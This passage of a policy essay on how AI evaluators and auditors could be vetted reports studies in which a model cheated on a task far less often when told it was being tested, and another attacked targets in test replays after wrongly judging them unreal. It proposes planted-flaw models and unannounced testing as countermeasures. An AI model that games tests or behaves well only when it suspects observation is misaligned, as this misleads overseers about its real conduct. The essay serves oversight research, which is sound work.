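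Another experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), points the other way. Given a task on which it could cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would lead a tester to greatly underestimate how often a model cheats.

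Developers' own reports don't yet settle the matter. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A government would need that estimate to know how much to trust a clean result.

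Drug inspectors face a milder version of the same problem, because a factory can tidy up before an announced visit. They therefore make some visits without warning and check old records. AI testers can similarly run the same task with and without signs of a test, and compare the results with records of real use. Assessors could make this comparison an indicator, and the bank of planted flaws could include models that misbehave only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

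Testers should also treat good and bad results differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that makes such mistakes in a test could also make them outside one. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, and vetting the tester can't fully make up for that.

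### Who could do the vetting

A voluntary scheme modelled on PIC/S would be the quickest to set up, because the international network already brings the main testing institutes together and could begin with audit visits. But with so few members, the scheme would struggle to refuse or expel anyone, and the members would be auditing each other.

AI developers might set up their own body to vet auditors. The industry standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed could test models and also set requirements for outside auditors. The companies have the money and know the technology best, but they would benefit from auditors who find few problems. The body would therefore need a government regulator above it, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, the American brokers' body.

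*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries' systems of AI oversight, much as the WHO lists medicines regulators, instead of certifying companies or models. Certified countries could refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments a much stronger reason to improve their oversight than PIC/S membership does. Governments would also press the organisation hard for certification, as they already press the WHO for listings, and the trade at stake could be far larger.

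*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the results it wants, and the regulators would compete to find better ways to achieve them. A private regulator can change its methods faster than a parliament can change a law, but companies could choose the most lenient regulator. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' results, and planted flaws would be one of the few ways to do so.

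*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concentrates on what auditors should do. It proposes that outside auditors assess developers against standards and verify their safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The case for such access is strong, since an auditor who sees only published material can't check much. But the access would make the auditor a target for spies and thieves, so those assessing the auditor would have to vet its security as carefully as its skill.

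Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits need rarer skills than pollution audits, but the temptation to please a paying client is the same. The Illinois law still lets the developer choose the auditor.

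Combining a peer club with a central evaluator looks most promising. Peers are well suited to observing an evaluation because they can tell a good question from a bad one, but they shouldn't write the planted-flaw test, since they would have to take it themselves. A small central team could build the models, keep the answers secret and replace the cases regularly. AuditBench shows that one research project can produce 56 flawed models. Those models and their training data are public, which is good for research but lets any institute practise on them, so an examiner would have to make new ones.
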